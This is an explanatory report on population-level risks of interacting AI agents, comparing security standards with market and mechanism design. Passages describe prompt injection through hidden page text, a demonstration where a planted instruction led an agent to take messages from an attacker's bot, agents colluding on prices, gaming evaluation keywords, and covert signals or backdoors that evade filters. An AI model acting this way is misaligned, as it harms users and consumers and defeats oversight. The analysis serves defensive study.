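# Population-Level Risks of AI Agents: Security Standards or Market and Mechanism Design

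## AI agents, security standards and mechanism design

An AI agent is a software system that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps. It plans, acts through tools such as a browser or a payment service, observes the result and repeats. Companies and individuals now run large numbers of agents, which increasingly interact with one another. These interactions can produce harms that no single agent causes alone. Pricing agents may settle on high prices, trading agents may all sell at once, and a malicious instruction may pass from one agent to the next. Computer security and economics both offer remedies for these population-level risks, and specialists disagree about which remedies to rely on most.

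### What an agent is, and how agents meet

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into three parts: a model that does the planning, a harness, which is the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as input, and a scaffold that adds the tools, memory and services the model can use. Words such as "plan" and "negotiate" describe patterns in what the system does, and the report stresses that they do not imply human-like understanding.

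OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a product announcement of 2 December 2026, gives an everyday example of the loop. A Dot, OpenAI's personal agent, notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Each step depends on the result of the previous one. If the policy covers only the first ten days after purchase, the agent should stop. The approval is a checkpoint in the harness, and a user who removes it makes the agent more autonomous.

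An agent's deployer is the person or organisation that puts it to work and can configure or stop it. The deployer of a Dot on a personal subscription is the subscriber, who decides which accounts it may use, although OpenAI built the agent and runs its model.

Agents with different deployers can interact without anyone planning it. Reid and colleagues use "link" for any channel through which one agent affects another. The channel can be as mundane as a calendar that two office assistants both edit. A customer's agent might exchange messages with the agent that handles a shop's enquiries, or one agent might publish a product description that another reads a week later and acts on. In a market, agents need no direct contact, since an agent that books the last cheap seat changes the price that every later agent finds.

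*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes two people who want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. Each has an agent, and both agents deal with a third that handles the booking. The first two could bid against each other, or one could give way in return for a payment, which it then spends on another request that matters more to its user.

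For any of this to work, agents need an interaction protocol, an agreed set of message formats and procedures for finding, identifying and dealing with one another or with tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers the connection between an agent and its tools or data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) covers messages between agents. A newer protocol, the *Personal Agent Protocol*, comes from Meta, the customer-service firm Sierra and six other companies, including Shopify, Stripe and Walmart, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026). In the hotel example on the protocol's site, any agent may search for rooms, an agent may see reservations after its user has signed in, and it may book only with the user's approval. Without these levels of access, a company must either block the agent or let it sign in as the customer and do everything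 the customer could do.

Personal agents came into wide use in the autumn of 2026. Meta released its agent, Muse, in the United States and Canada on 8 September, and by 21 October more than 10 million people had set one up (Osmonbekov (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). A quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, and purchases averaged more than $200. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots, until then a feature of its $100-a-month plan, to subscribers who pay $20, and made it available in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (Forlini (2026), *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

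Purchases by agents have grown quickly from what must have been a small base. *Agentic BFCM* (Forter, 2026), a data page from a fraud-prevention company, reports that agent-placed orders at the company's client merchants between 26 and 30 November were 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. The figure covers only one vendor's network, and neither Muse nor Dots existed a year earlier. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle the transaction. Forter also found that only 20% of agent orders in the week of 23 November went through a commerce protocol, so a rule built into those protocols would have missed the other 80%.

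Businesses have been slower to connect their own agents. Reid and colleagues consulted firms up to mid-2026 and concluded that companies rarely linked agents by design, and that customer-facing agents mostly had narrow tasks and strict guardrails. Consumers' agents had begun to appear as "users" of those services even before the release of Muse.

### What a security standard contains

A security control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits unauthorised or harmful action in a system. A security standard is a published set of controls or requirements against which an assessor can check a system or organisation. Each requirement involves an asset to protect, a threat to that asset (what could happen to it, and through whom), a control that addresses the threat, and a conformity check, which is a procedure for verifying that the control is in place.

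Least privilege is the common practice of giving each user or program only the access its task requires. In the hotel example, the asset is a guest's account with a stored payment card. The threat is an attacker who hides text on a travel page telling any agent that reads it to book the most expensive suite. This can work because language models sometimes treat text they come across as an instruction. As a control, the hotel issues the agent a credential that can only read the guest's reservations. The hotel's server then refuses any payment request from the agent, whatever the hidden text said. To check conformity, an assessor tries to pay with a read-only credential and confirms that the server refuses the request and logs it.

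The check has a yes-or-no answer that does not depend on how well the language model resists deception. This is a large part of why security standards are attractive for agents, whose behaviour is otherwise hard to predict.

Reid and colleagues call least privilege a prevention control. A rule that suspends an account after ten bookings in a minute would be a recovery control, since it limits a failure already under way. They class identity and logging as foundational because other controls rely on them. For example, a hotel can hardly suspend the right agent if it cannot tell one from another.

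### Externalities

Suppose every agent has valid credentials, and each traveller's agent holds refundable rooms at five hotels, then cancels four the day before arrival. Each hold is authorised and costs the traveller nothing. Meanwhile, the hotels turn guests away, and other travellers find the town full or pay more for the remaining rooms. Economists call such an effect an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others and is not included in the price the actor pays.

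A security engineer could cap the number of holds per account. This might help, but a cap of five would change nothing because every traveller already holds five rooms or fewer, and a cap of one would shut out a family that needs two. An economist would usually charge a fee equal to the cost a hold imposes on others. If an idle hold costs other people about $8 on average, an $8 fee still lets the family hold two rooms but makes most speculative holds a waste of money. It is then difficult to estimate the $8 and to get every hotel to charge it, since each would like to attract bookings by waiving it.

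### Mechanism design, with one auction worked through

Mechanism design is a branch of economics in which researchers start with a desired outcome and look for rules of a game that would lead self-interested players to produce it. This reverses the usual approach in game theory, which is to take the rules as given and work out how people will play.

Three agents are trying to book the last room in a hotel for their users, who would pay at most $180, $150 and $120. The agents are the players, and the amounts are private information because each agent knows only its own user's figure. The goal is to give the room to the person who values it most. The hotel cannot rely on asking the agents for these amounts, because an agent that expects to pay what it declares has a reason to declare less.

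In a sealed-bid second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, each agent submits one secret bid. The highest bidder gets the room and pays the second-highest bid. The table shows the outcomes for the agent whose user values the room at $180 when the highest rival bid is $150 and when it is $190.

| Its bid | Highest rival bid $150 | Highest rival bid $190 |
|---|---|---|
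| $140 | Loses: gain $0 | Loses: gain $0 |
| $180 (honest) | Wins, pays $150: gain $30 | Loses: gain $0 |
| $200 | Wins, pays $150: gain $30 | Wins, pays $190: loss $10 |

An honest bid is never worse than any other bid. The agent's bid determines only whether it wins, not what it pays. If the user's true value is *v* and the highest rival bid is *p*, the agent gains *v* − *p* by winning and nothing by losing, so it should win when *v* is greater than *p* and lose when *v* is smaller. Bidding exactly *v* always achieves this.

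An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. If all three agents bid honestly, the first wins and pays $150. The second could win the room only by bidding above $180, and would then pay $180 for something worth $150 to its user. The third would lose even more by outbidding the first, so no agent gains by changing its bid. Rules are incentive compatible when each player does best by acting on its true private information. This auction meets a strong form of that condition because honest bidding is best for each agent whatever the others bid.

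In an auction where the winner pays its own bid, an honest bid of $180 would win but gain nothing, so a bidder profits by guessing the rival's bid and going just above it. Better guessers therefore get better prices, an advantage they don't have in the second-price auction. Tomašev and colleagues cite early studies in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users, and worry that people with weaker agents will lose out.

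The result rests on assumptions that agents could break. In equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone, but two agents may gain by changing theirs together. If the second agent agrees to stay out, the first wins at $120 instead of $150, and the two can split the $30 at the hotel's expense. Tomašev and colleagues describe paying another agent to give way as a form of coordination, but between rival bidders such a payment could amount to this kind of collusion. The auction also assumes that each bid comes from a real, separate bidder. A dishonest hotel that could see the bids and enter a false one of $179 would collect $179. Preventing that requires authentication and confidentiality, which are ordinary security controls.

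### The dispute

Few people on either side would abolish the other's tools. They differ over where the main effort should go.

The strongest argument for security standards is that a population of agents can only cause harm through individual agents' access to accounts, tools or channels, and controls on identity, permissions and shutdown can restrict that access whatever the cause of the harm. Outsiders can test these controls before anything goes wrong. Without these controls, no authority could enforce a fine or a market rule, because nobody could establish whose agent did what.

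Advocates of rules on markets and incentives reply that agents can settle into an equilibrium that harms other people even when every agent is authenticated, authorised and uncompromised, because each deployer gains most from behaviour that adds to the harm. Tighter controls on each agent don't change those payoffs, so the remedy has to change how agents may interact, or what their deployers earn and pay.

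Standards bodies and security agencies usually write security standards, while exchange and platform operators and financial supervisors write market rules on matters such as entry, fees, disclosure or trading halts. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), for example, is a US government programme of voluntary guidelines and research on agent identity. Competition authorities act against firms that fix prices. Market rules bind everyone in the market, but a security standard generally binds only those who adopt it, unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. An assessor can judge whether an organisation meets a standard using evidence from that organisation alone, whereas a supervisor looking for collusion needs prices and orders from many firms at once.

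Shopping agents already raise questions of both security standards and mechanism design. The Personal Agent Protocol covers sign-in and permissions, which an assessor could test in the way described for the hotel. Meta, one of its developers, plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps to complete a sale, and Osmonbekov points out that customers who delegate their browsing to Muse give Meta more influence over which sellers they find. Even a flawless result on the permissions test would not show whether the incentive created by such a fee would tilt an agent's choices towards the sellers that pay it.

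## What makes a risk a property of the population

The room shortage in the hotel example arose because most agents held spare rooms at once, so no single agent caused it. A population-level risk is a risk of harm that depends on how agents interact or resemble one another, and that may remain when each agent passes its own checks. The population is many agents, usually with different deployers, that affect one another directly or through a shared environment such as a booking market.

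A risk is population-level only if it depends on the presence of other agents, however many people it harms. Suppose a hotel chain's own agent has a faulty refund rule and overcharges 50,000 guests in one night. This is not a population-level risk, because the same thing would happen if no other agent existed, and the chain can end it by switching the agent off. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) similarly leaves out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system.

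A risk is not a property of the population just because many agents fail, if they fail independently. Suppose 10,000 booking agents each have a 1% chance per day of booking the wrong date. On average 100 of them fail each day, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the daily count is nearly always between 70 and 130, and an insurer could price the risk. Now suppose all 10,000 run on the same model, and the 1% is the daily chance of a faulty update that makes every one of them book the wrong date. The average is still 100 failures a day, but on most days no agents fail, and on about one day in 100 they all do. Each agent's failure rate is the same in both cases, so that rate alone would not distinguish them.

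Even a slight resemblance between agents can make the number of failures vary much more. If *n* agents each fail with probability *p*, and the failures of any two have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the number of failures is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]. In the booking example, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 10 to 100.

Buying different models may reduce this correlation less than a deployer hopes. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This suggests that models share many of their blind spots, though the figure is not a value of *ρ* because it covers only the cases where both models were wrong.

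### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of agent groups by whether cooperation between the agents is desirable and how far their objectives agree.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but fail to act together. In one experiment, researchers trained one language model on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is long out of date. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as agents get better at communicating, except when they have no time to communicate.

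Conflict, in the broad sense used here, covers any case in which agents with different but overlapping objectives reach one outcome when they could have reached another that was better for at least one of them and worse for none. The hotel holds are an example, because most travellers would do better if everyone held fewer rooms. Hammond and colleagues give the similar case of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Making the assistant more faithful to its user would not help, because the user wants the choice of tables.

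Collusion is unwanted cooperation, typically between sellers who should be competing. Petrol stations in Germany, for example, earned higher margins after they adopted pricing algorithms that respond to competitors' prices. Hammond and colleagues warn that more capable agents, pursuing the same objectives with more skill, could make both conflict and collusion worse.

### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues identify seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures, largely regardless of the agents' goals.

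| Risk factor | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not | A buyer's agent cannot confirm that a used car is sound, so a good sale falls through |
| Network effects | The links between agents change how the whole group behaves | After AI models had rewritten news articles eight times, a model reading them answered under 60% of factual questions correctly, down from about 96% |
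| Selection pressures | Training and users' choices favour some behaviours over others | Developers who score agents on beating rivals may end up with more aggressive agents |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents keep adapting to one another | In 2011 two pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or can make believable threats | Ransomware works better when the attacker can guarantee to restore the data after payment |
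| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that none of its members has | Separate tools for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and making chemicals could together design a dangerous compound |
| Multi-agent security | Interaction creates new methods of attack and new targets | Agents with limited access each collect a harmless fragment of information, and together they piece out a secret |

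Multi-agent security, the study of threats that arise or grow through interaction between agents, is one of the seven factors. The taxonomy therefore gives no reason to leave population-level risks entirely to economists, or entirely to security specialists, since the other six factors can all cause harm without an attacker. The categories also overlap. For instance, an attack that spreads from agent to agent exploits network effects, and a deceptive seller exploits an information asymmetry.

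The evidence for the seven is uneven. Emergent agency is the only one for which Hammond and colleagues offer no case study, and they call their discussion of it speculative. Reid and colleagues cite simulations by Ashery and colleagues in which groups of language-model agents settled on shared conventions and developed collective biases without central direction. These simulations are some evidence of group-level behaviour, but a shared convention is very different from a dangerous goal.

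### Two tests and four cases

Two tests help to decide whether a harm is population-level. The audit test is whether the harm would remain if every agent passed its own security audit, which examines one agent at a time to confirm that controls such as authentication and least privilege work. The deployer test is whether any single deployer could end the harm for everyone, rather than only protect itself, by reconfiguring or stopping its own agents.

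| Case | Would it remain if every agent passed its audit? | Could a single deployer remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | Mostly no | Yes |
| Price cartel | Yes | Sometimes, at its own expense |
| Simultaneous selling | Yes | No, unless it runs a large share of the agents |
| Spreading attack | Often | No, once it has spread |

A thief who takes a guest's credential from a badly secured agent can use it until it expires or someone revokes it. An audit of that agent would cover how it stores credentials and what they permit. Audits miss things, but the remaining risk concerns one agent, and its deployer can have the credential cancelled. Even if the credential opened a million accounts, the enormous harm would not be population-level, because it would come from one agent's poor security.

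For the cartel, suppose the pricing agents of two hotels settle on $200 a night when competition would bring the price down to $150. Each agent logs in properly, changes only its own hotel's prices and never contacts the other, so an auditor would find nothing wrong. A hotel with enough rooms could break the cartel by charging $150 whatever its rival does, but it would give up profit. The deployer test therefore has to separate what a deployer can do from what it has reason to do. Reid and colleagues point out that collusion, unlike most of the failures they examine, typically benefits the deployers, while consumers bear the cost.

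Simultaneous selling is a clearer case. Suppose 1,000 agents of equal size all sell a stock once its price has fallen by 5%. Every order is authorised and within its deployer's risk limits. If one deployer switches its agent off, the other 999 still sell, and 99.9% of the pressure on the price remains. A deployer that ran 600 of the agents could remove 60% of the pressure, and the case would start to look like large-scale harm by a single actor.

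If an audit could guarantee that every agent ignores malicious instructions, no attack would spread. In practice, an audit is more likely to show that an agent resists most attempts. Suppose each agent resists 95% of malicious messages, which might look respectable in an audit, and a compromised agent sends one to each of 40 others. It will compromise two more on average, so the attack will grow. A deployer can disconnect its own agents, but this does not stop agents elsewhere that are already passing the message on.

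*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found experimentally that adversaries can misuse combinations of AI models even when each model is safe on its own. Testing the models one by one would have missed this risk. The experiments used models from that period, so they establish that the problem can occur but provide little evidence of how often it occurs with current models.

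### Who is able to act

The result of the deployer test depends heavily on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of governance by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. An insurer might run one agent that reads claims, another that assesses them and a third that arranges payment. Interaction between the agents can still cause harm, for example when the assessing agent accepts an error from the reading agent and passes it on. But the insurer can change any agent or any link between them, so it is always in a position to remove the harm.

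Under federated governance, several organisations run agents under agreed rules, as sellers do on an online marketplace. Control is split between the deployers, the agreement they have signed and whoever operates the shared infrastructure. How much an individual deployer can contribute varies with the harm:

- Against spreading attacks, deployers can filter incoming text, rephrase messages before passing them on and reduce their agents' permissions. The agreement can require joint security exercises, and the operator can confine agents to monitored channels and tag data with its origin.
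- Against collusion, deployers can monitor their agents' messages and reasoning. Since successful collusion is profitable, Reid and colleagues argue that the agreement has to make such measures compulsory. The operator can look for prices that rise together and suspend the agents involved.
- Against simultaneous action, Reid and colleagues list no measure at all for the individual deployer. They propose compulsory delays before an agent's decision takes effect, and circuit breakers, which are rules that slow or halt activity automatically once a measured threshold is crossed. Both belong to the operator.

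In open environments, agents meet unknown counterparts and no central authority governs them. A deployer can restrict its agent to a narrow task, such as answering questions from a product catalogue, or give it more freedom and join other deployers in voluntarily adopting common standards, for example on identity. In either case, Reid and colleagues advise the deployer to treat every counterpart as potentially hostile and to cap how fast its agent can act and how many resources it can use. Other parties can help in limited ways. The publisher of a software tool can sign it cryptographically so that agents can check where it came from, and the operator of a tool directory can withdraw a compromised tool.

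Reid and colleagues say that an organisation enters a tier through its own deployment decisions. Their examples suggest that it can also enter one by accident, for example when customers start sending agents to a service built for people. They also describe a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs in which a planted instruction caused an agent to open a new chat channel and take messages from an attacker's bot. The deployer had confined the agent to a governed environment, but it was then, in effect, operating in an open one.

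Several risks in open environments are not the responsibility of any existing actor. The first concerns agent identity, a persistent and verifiable identifier that ties an agent to a responsible person or organisation. The technical standards are mature, but no widely trusted body issues such identities, and no body could make every deployer use them. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. Without reliable identities, one owner can pose as hundreds of satisfied customers and give its own agent an excellent reputation.

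Emergency halts are another gap. A stock exchange can stop trading on its own systems, but no single operator can halt a failure that is spreading across marketplaces, identity providers and model registries. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted other companies' business while trying. Monitoring has a similar problem. No platform handles all the agents' interactions, so nobody has the data to notice that a small group is gaining disproportionate influence.

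Finally, some harms result from many individually reasonable actions, with no decisive contributor for the victims to pursue. Hammond and colleagues describe two legal difficulties. If neither the developer nor the user of an agent intended a harm or ought reasonably to have expected it, both may escape liability. If several parties are liable, a court still has to divide the responsibility among them. Joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, could help with the second difficulty but not the first.

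The gap is probably narrower for price fixing than for identity or emergency halts. Competition authorities can investigate sellers whether or not those sellers share a platform, and Reid and colleagues deliberately leave regulation and law to others. It is less certain that the law covers agents that reach high prices without any agreement. Hammond and colleagues note that existing legislation may not apply to some forms of collusion between AI systems.

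### The level of the harm and the level of the remedy

A harm that agents cause jointly may still be preventable by changing each agent individually. A cartel is a joint harm, for example, but a developer could try to train each model not to collude. If the training worked on every pricing agent in a market, the cartel would disappear without any change to the market's rules.

Sellers profit from collusion, so they have little reason to choose a model that refuses to take part. Hammond and colleagues similarly argue that modifying agents' objectives is unlikely to help with conflict when self-interested parties develop the agents independently. A remedy applied to individual agents may therefore need a market rule to be widely adopted.

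The faulty update that hit 10,000 booking agents is the reverse case, an individual fault with a joint effect. No single deployer could have removed the harm for everyone, but the developer of the shared model could have done so by correcting one piece of software. The answer to the deployer test can therefore be "no" even when a single company holds the remedy. There are also joint remedies. Hammond and colleagues suggest diversifying the underlying models, and say that for the most important systems, regulators might need to control whether models update at the same time. Staggered updates would leave the fault in place but reduce the number of agents that fail at once.

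A joint remedy can help even with a stolen credential, which is an individual problem on both tests. If hotels shared a list of cancelled credentials, a thief could not use one at the next hotel after the first had rejected it.

Advocates of market rules or security controls have to say who would apply their remedy and whether that party has a reason to do so. It is not enough to show that a harm arises from interaction, in the case of market rules, or from a flaw in one component, in the case of security controls.

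### Whether it all reduces to individual agents

A sceptic could object that a population is nothing more than its members. If we knew exactly how each agent was built and what information it received when, we could work out everything the group would do. On this view, "population-level risk" is a name for facts about individual agents that nobody has collected, and better audits would make the category unnecessary.

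Audits of individual agents are not enough to determine the harm a population can cause. Take two populations of 1,000 trading agents, identical except that each agent in the first trades a different share, while all the agents in the second trade the same one. An audit of each agent's controls gives the same results in both populations. When prices fall by 5%, the first population sells a little of every share, while the second sells so much of one share that its price can collapse. The harm therefore also depends on how the agents are connected, which is not a fact about any one of them.

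Predicting the outcome from audits of individual agents would, in principle, take a record of how each agent behaves in every situation, including those that other agents create, and a complete map of the connections between agents. But that map already describes the population, and the calculation is infeasible at any realistic size. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, not counting larger groups. Reid and colleagues add that repeated runs from the same starting point can end differently, and that a deployer cannot inspect other organisations' agents.

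A group can pose such risks without having a mind or goals of its own. Hammond and colleagues distinguish emergent behaviour, which no member shows when viewed individually, from accumulation, in which the members' contributions simply add up. They class the misuse that Jones and colleagues found, in which someone combines models, as accumulation, yet tests of each model alone fail to reveal the danger. Examining agents one at a time can therefore miss a risk even when it can be fully explained in terms of individual agents.

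The sceptic is right that changing the rule in every agent can change the outcome, since the outcome depends partly on the rule each agent follows. If each of the 1,000 sellers waited a random time of up to an hour before selling, about 17 orders would arrive each minute on average instead of all 1,000 at once, which would give buyers time to respond. But in a falling market each deployer would rather sell early than late, so few would accept the delay unless someone with authority over all of them required it.

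## The case for security standards and where their reach ends

Each of the 1,000 sell orders in the last example has to pass through a broker's server before it can affect the price. The broker could refuse an order, delay it, or record whose agent sent it. The argument for security standards extends this observation to agents in general:

1. Individual agents carry out joint harms through actions at identifiable interfaces, such as a booking server, a payment service or a message channel.
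2. Controls at those interfaces can stop the actions, limit them, or trace them to a responsible person.
3. Assessors can audit such controls, and organisations can adopt them now.
4. Companies and governments should therefore deal with population-level risks by extending security standards.

Unlike fees and fines, controls also work on agents and people that do not respond to incentives. An $8 fee on idle hotel holds deters a deployer that watches its costs, but not a thief who pays with a stolen card or an agent following instructions hidden on a travel page. A server can stop both the thief and the agent by refusing their requests.

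### Whether harmful actions pass through identifiable interfaces

The first premise holds for nearly everything an agent does. Agents act through tools, and a tool's operator can apply a control without knowing anything about the model that generated the request.

Joint harms can also come from inaction, though. If 1,000 agents that normally buy a stock all stop buying, its price may collapse, and a broker would have no orders to intercept.

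An interface is also easier to identify than the agent using it. NIST's *Back to the Future* explains that companies can largely manage the identities of their own agents with existing standards, but have little or no control over the identity of a consumer's agent. If the consumer has shared a password with the agent, the company may struggle to tell it from a person. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but this work is early. Without such credentials, a company that wants to limit each agent can in practice only limit each account.

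Even when every agent is identified, the harm may not be visible at any single interface. If the 1,000 sellers use 40 brokers, each broker receives about 25 orders, which could look like ordinary business.

### What a control at an interface can do

A control can stop a harmful action if some feature of that action separates it from harmless ones. For example, a control can block a payment request because the agent's credential is read-only. A hotel's price of $200 has no such feature, because the hotel might charge that much when the town is full or when its pricing agent has settled into a cartel. The request that changes the price looks the same in both cases, and telling them apart would require data on demand, costs and the prices of other hotels.

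Asking a person to approve each action does not solve this, because even an attentive person who approves one sale does not see the other 999. Fisher and Galluzzo also warn of consent fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" without thinking. Attackers already exploit this habit by flooding users with login prompts until they accept one.

A fixed cap on each agent's sales can be too loose when many agents are selling and too strict when few are. Suppose buyers can absorb 20,000 shares a minute. If each agent may sell 100 shares a minute, 1,000 agents that all respect the cap can sell 100,000. In general, *n* agents that may each sell at most *c* shares can sell *nc* in total, so keeping the total within a safe level *L* requires a cap of *L*/*n*, or 20 shares in this example. On a quiet day with only 50 sellers, that cap would hold sales to 1,000 shares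 a minute, a twentieth of what buyers could absorb. A better rule would adjust the cap to the number of active sellers, or let them bid for the available capacity. But someone would then have to count sellers across all 40 brokers and decide who goes first.

Of the controls, tracing has the best evidence from real use, although that evidence comes from a single deployment. In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe agents they deployed to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The agents resolved about four in five cases on the same day, whereas manual processing had taken several days. An internal audit then found two failures that adversarial testing had not revealed. The system had logged the agents' tool calls, but nobody could match the logs to the resulting decisions. The agents were also still retrieving an old policy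 and kept demanding checks that customers no longer needed.

To make decisions traceable, Guda and colleagues had to record the messages passing between agents and tie each record to a case number. This is a good argument for audits and for standards that specify what a log must contain. But the tracing depended on one organisation having access to the whole chain. In a sell-off or a cartel, the relevant logs belong to competing companies, and no shared case number connects them.

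### What organisations can adopt now

Some of the necessary standards are older than AI agents. OAuth lets a user give a program limited access to an account without handing over a password, and SPIFFE gives running software a cryptographic identity. Fisher and Galluzzo say that organisations can already use standards like these to issue short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials. For example, an agent could receive a credential that covers one booking and expires when the booking is complete.

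Guidance written specifically for agents has been slower. In August 2025 NIST published a concept paper on control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to a particular technology. NIST aimed to release the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. By 20 October 2026, the date of the latest update to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, it had released only an annotated outline for predictive AI. The overlay for multi-agent systems was still a proposed use case. (The project's new name follows a September executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. It does not indicate a change in the technology covered.)

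The agency's work on agent identity is also at the planning stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked for comments on a possible demonstration project. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a November conference session that still described the project as planned. The project's current page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and invites more.

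Guda and colleagues note that in April 2026 US bank supervisors also left generative and agentic AI out of their revised guidance on managing models, on the grounds that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to rely on their general risk management instead.

The most detailed guidance on threats from interacting agents comes from OWASP, a non-profit security community. Its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) helps developers work out what could go wrong in a system of several agents. Later that year, OWASP (2025) published a list of the ten main risks for agentic applications, including insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents. The European standards organisation ETSI has a more general baseline, EN 304 223, which sets out 13 principles for securing AI models and systems from design to disposal.

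These documents differ in whether they address one system, a link between systems or a whole population.

| Document | What it covers when there are several agents | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, AI Agent Standards Initiative | Voluntary guidelines, and research on identity for interactions between agents | Links |
| Booth and colleagues, identity concept paper | Identification, authorisation and logging for a company's own agents | One organisation's systems and their links to tools and data |
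| NIST, control overlays | Proposed controls for agents that cooperate on complex goals | One system |
| ETSI, EN 304 223 | Duties for those who develop and operate an AI system, including duties on its supply chain | One system and its suppliers |
| OWASP, threat modelling guide | Threats to agents that coordinate towards shared or distributed goals | Mainly one system, including its internal links |
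| OWASP, agentic risk list | Spoofed messages, and faults that spread through automated processes | Links and, for cascading failures, potentially a population |

The standards leave out populations of agents partly by choice. Booth and colleagues focus on companies' internal agents because companies can see and control them better, and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* defines multi-agent systems as agents "working in concert", which fits the agents in an insurer's claims department better than a thousand rival trading agents. The overlays are also meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. A hotel cartel violates none of these, because nobody steals or corrupts data and the booking service keeps running.

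Cascading failures come closest to a population-level risk. The trade publication SC Media reports that the symptoms OWASP describes include spread between tenants, the customers who share a platform. But the remedies mostly work inside a single system. *OWASP / Agentic Top 10*, a version of the list with 41 controls from the AI testing company LatticeFlow, calls for quotas and circuit breakers between the component that plans an action and the one that carries it out, and for human review before an agent's high-risk output reaches other agents. These measures would slow a failure that is leaving one deployer's system but would not warn other deployers to prepare for it.

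LatticeFlow also shows how far assessors can currently check such controls. For agents that run on Anthropic's Claude platform, one test checks whether an agent can contact only approved network addresses, which has a clear answer. In another test, an automated attacker spends several turns trying to lure an agent outside its intended task. But one of the tests for resistance to malicious instructions checks only whether the developer's standing instructions tell the agent to distrust its inputs. An agent could pass this test and still obey a malicious message. LatticeFlow lists no tests for the four controls on communication between agents, such as signed messages and mutual authentication, even though these controls matter most for interaction. Assessors could probably build such tests, since a signature is either valid or not, but for now the third premise is better supported for single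 agents than for the links between them.

### Threats missing from the OWASP guide

In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) compare the guide with research on interacting agents. They describe 17 kinds of threat and judge that the guide misses ten and covers the other seven only in part. They explain how each threat arises and give an example of it.

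Several of the ten missing threats can arise without an attacker. A planning agent may pass on a goal so vague that the agent carrying it out misuses its tools. Agents may learn to include the keywords an evaluation script checks for rather than solve the task, and a badly designed benchmark can reward them for it. An agent may also mix up instructions from different colleagues on a shared message board.

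In other cases an agent has too much authority or influence. An agent meant only to verify work may inherit permission to carry it out, or a planning agent may force through an action despite the verifier's objections. An agent may also get faulty work approved just by sounding confident.

Two of the missing threats resemble population-level risks more closely. In covert coordination, agents develop shared signals that a content filter doesn't detect. In what Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt call heterogeneous exploits, an attacker splits a harmful task among different models, each of which behaves acceptably on its own. Jones and colleagues demonstrated this kind of misuse experimentally a year earlier.

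The remaining gap concerns the side effects of security controls. A filter that removes suspicious text from a query may also remove context, causing a database to return the wrong records or sensitive ones. Rephrasing messages can distort them in the same way. Reid and colleagues recommend both filtering and rephrasing against attacks that spread, so a standard that required these controls would need to include a check of how they affect legitimate messages.

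The guide partly covers seven threats, including collusion, gradual changes to a goal as agents pass it along, and errors that other agents accept without checking. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt add hidden backdoors that let copies of the same model coordinate, and agents that attack one another because their objectives partly conflict.

They propose tests for these threats. Testers could delay or corrupt messages to see whether the rest of the system keeps working. They could plant false or harmful content in a few agents and measure how far it spreads through networks of different shapes. In a game with hidden traitors, they could score how consistently each side votes together. These tests measure a group, so they could reveal problems that an audit of one agent would miss. But the testers need to run the whole group, and no deployer can do that with its competitors' agents.

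The extension is much more thorough about failures within a system than about markets. Its main example of collusion is a verifier that approves everything an executor produces, because both then appear to succeed. The system's owner has every reason to fix this, whereas hotels in a price cartel have a reason to leave the collusion in place. Most of the examples involve planners, executors and verifiers within one system, and none limits prices or total activity. The examples are also only illustrations, without estimates of how often each threat occurs.

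### What agent protocols fix and what they leave open

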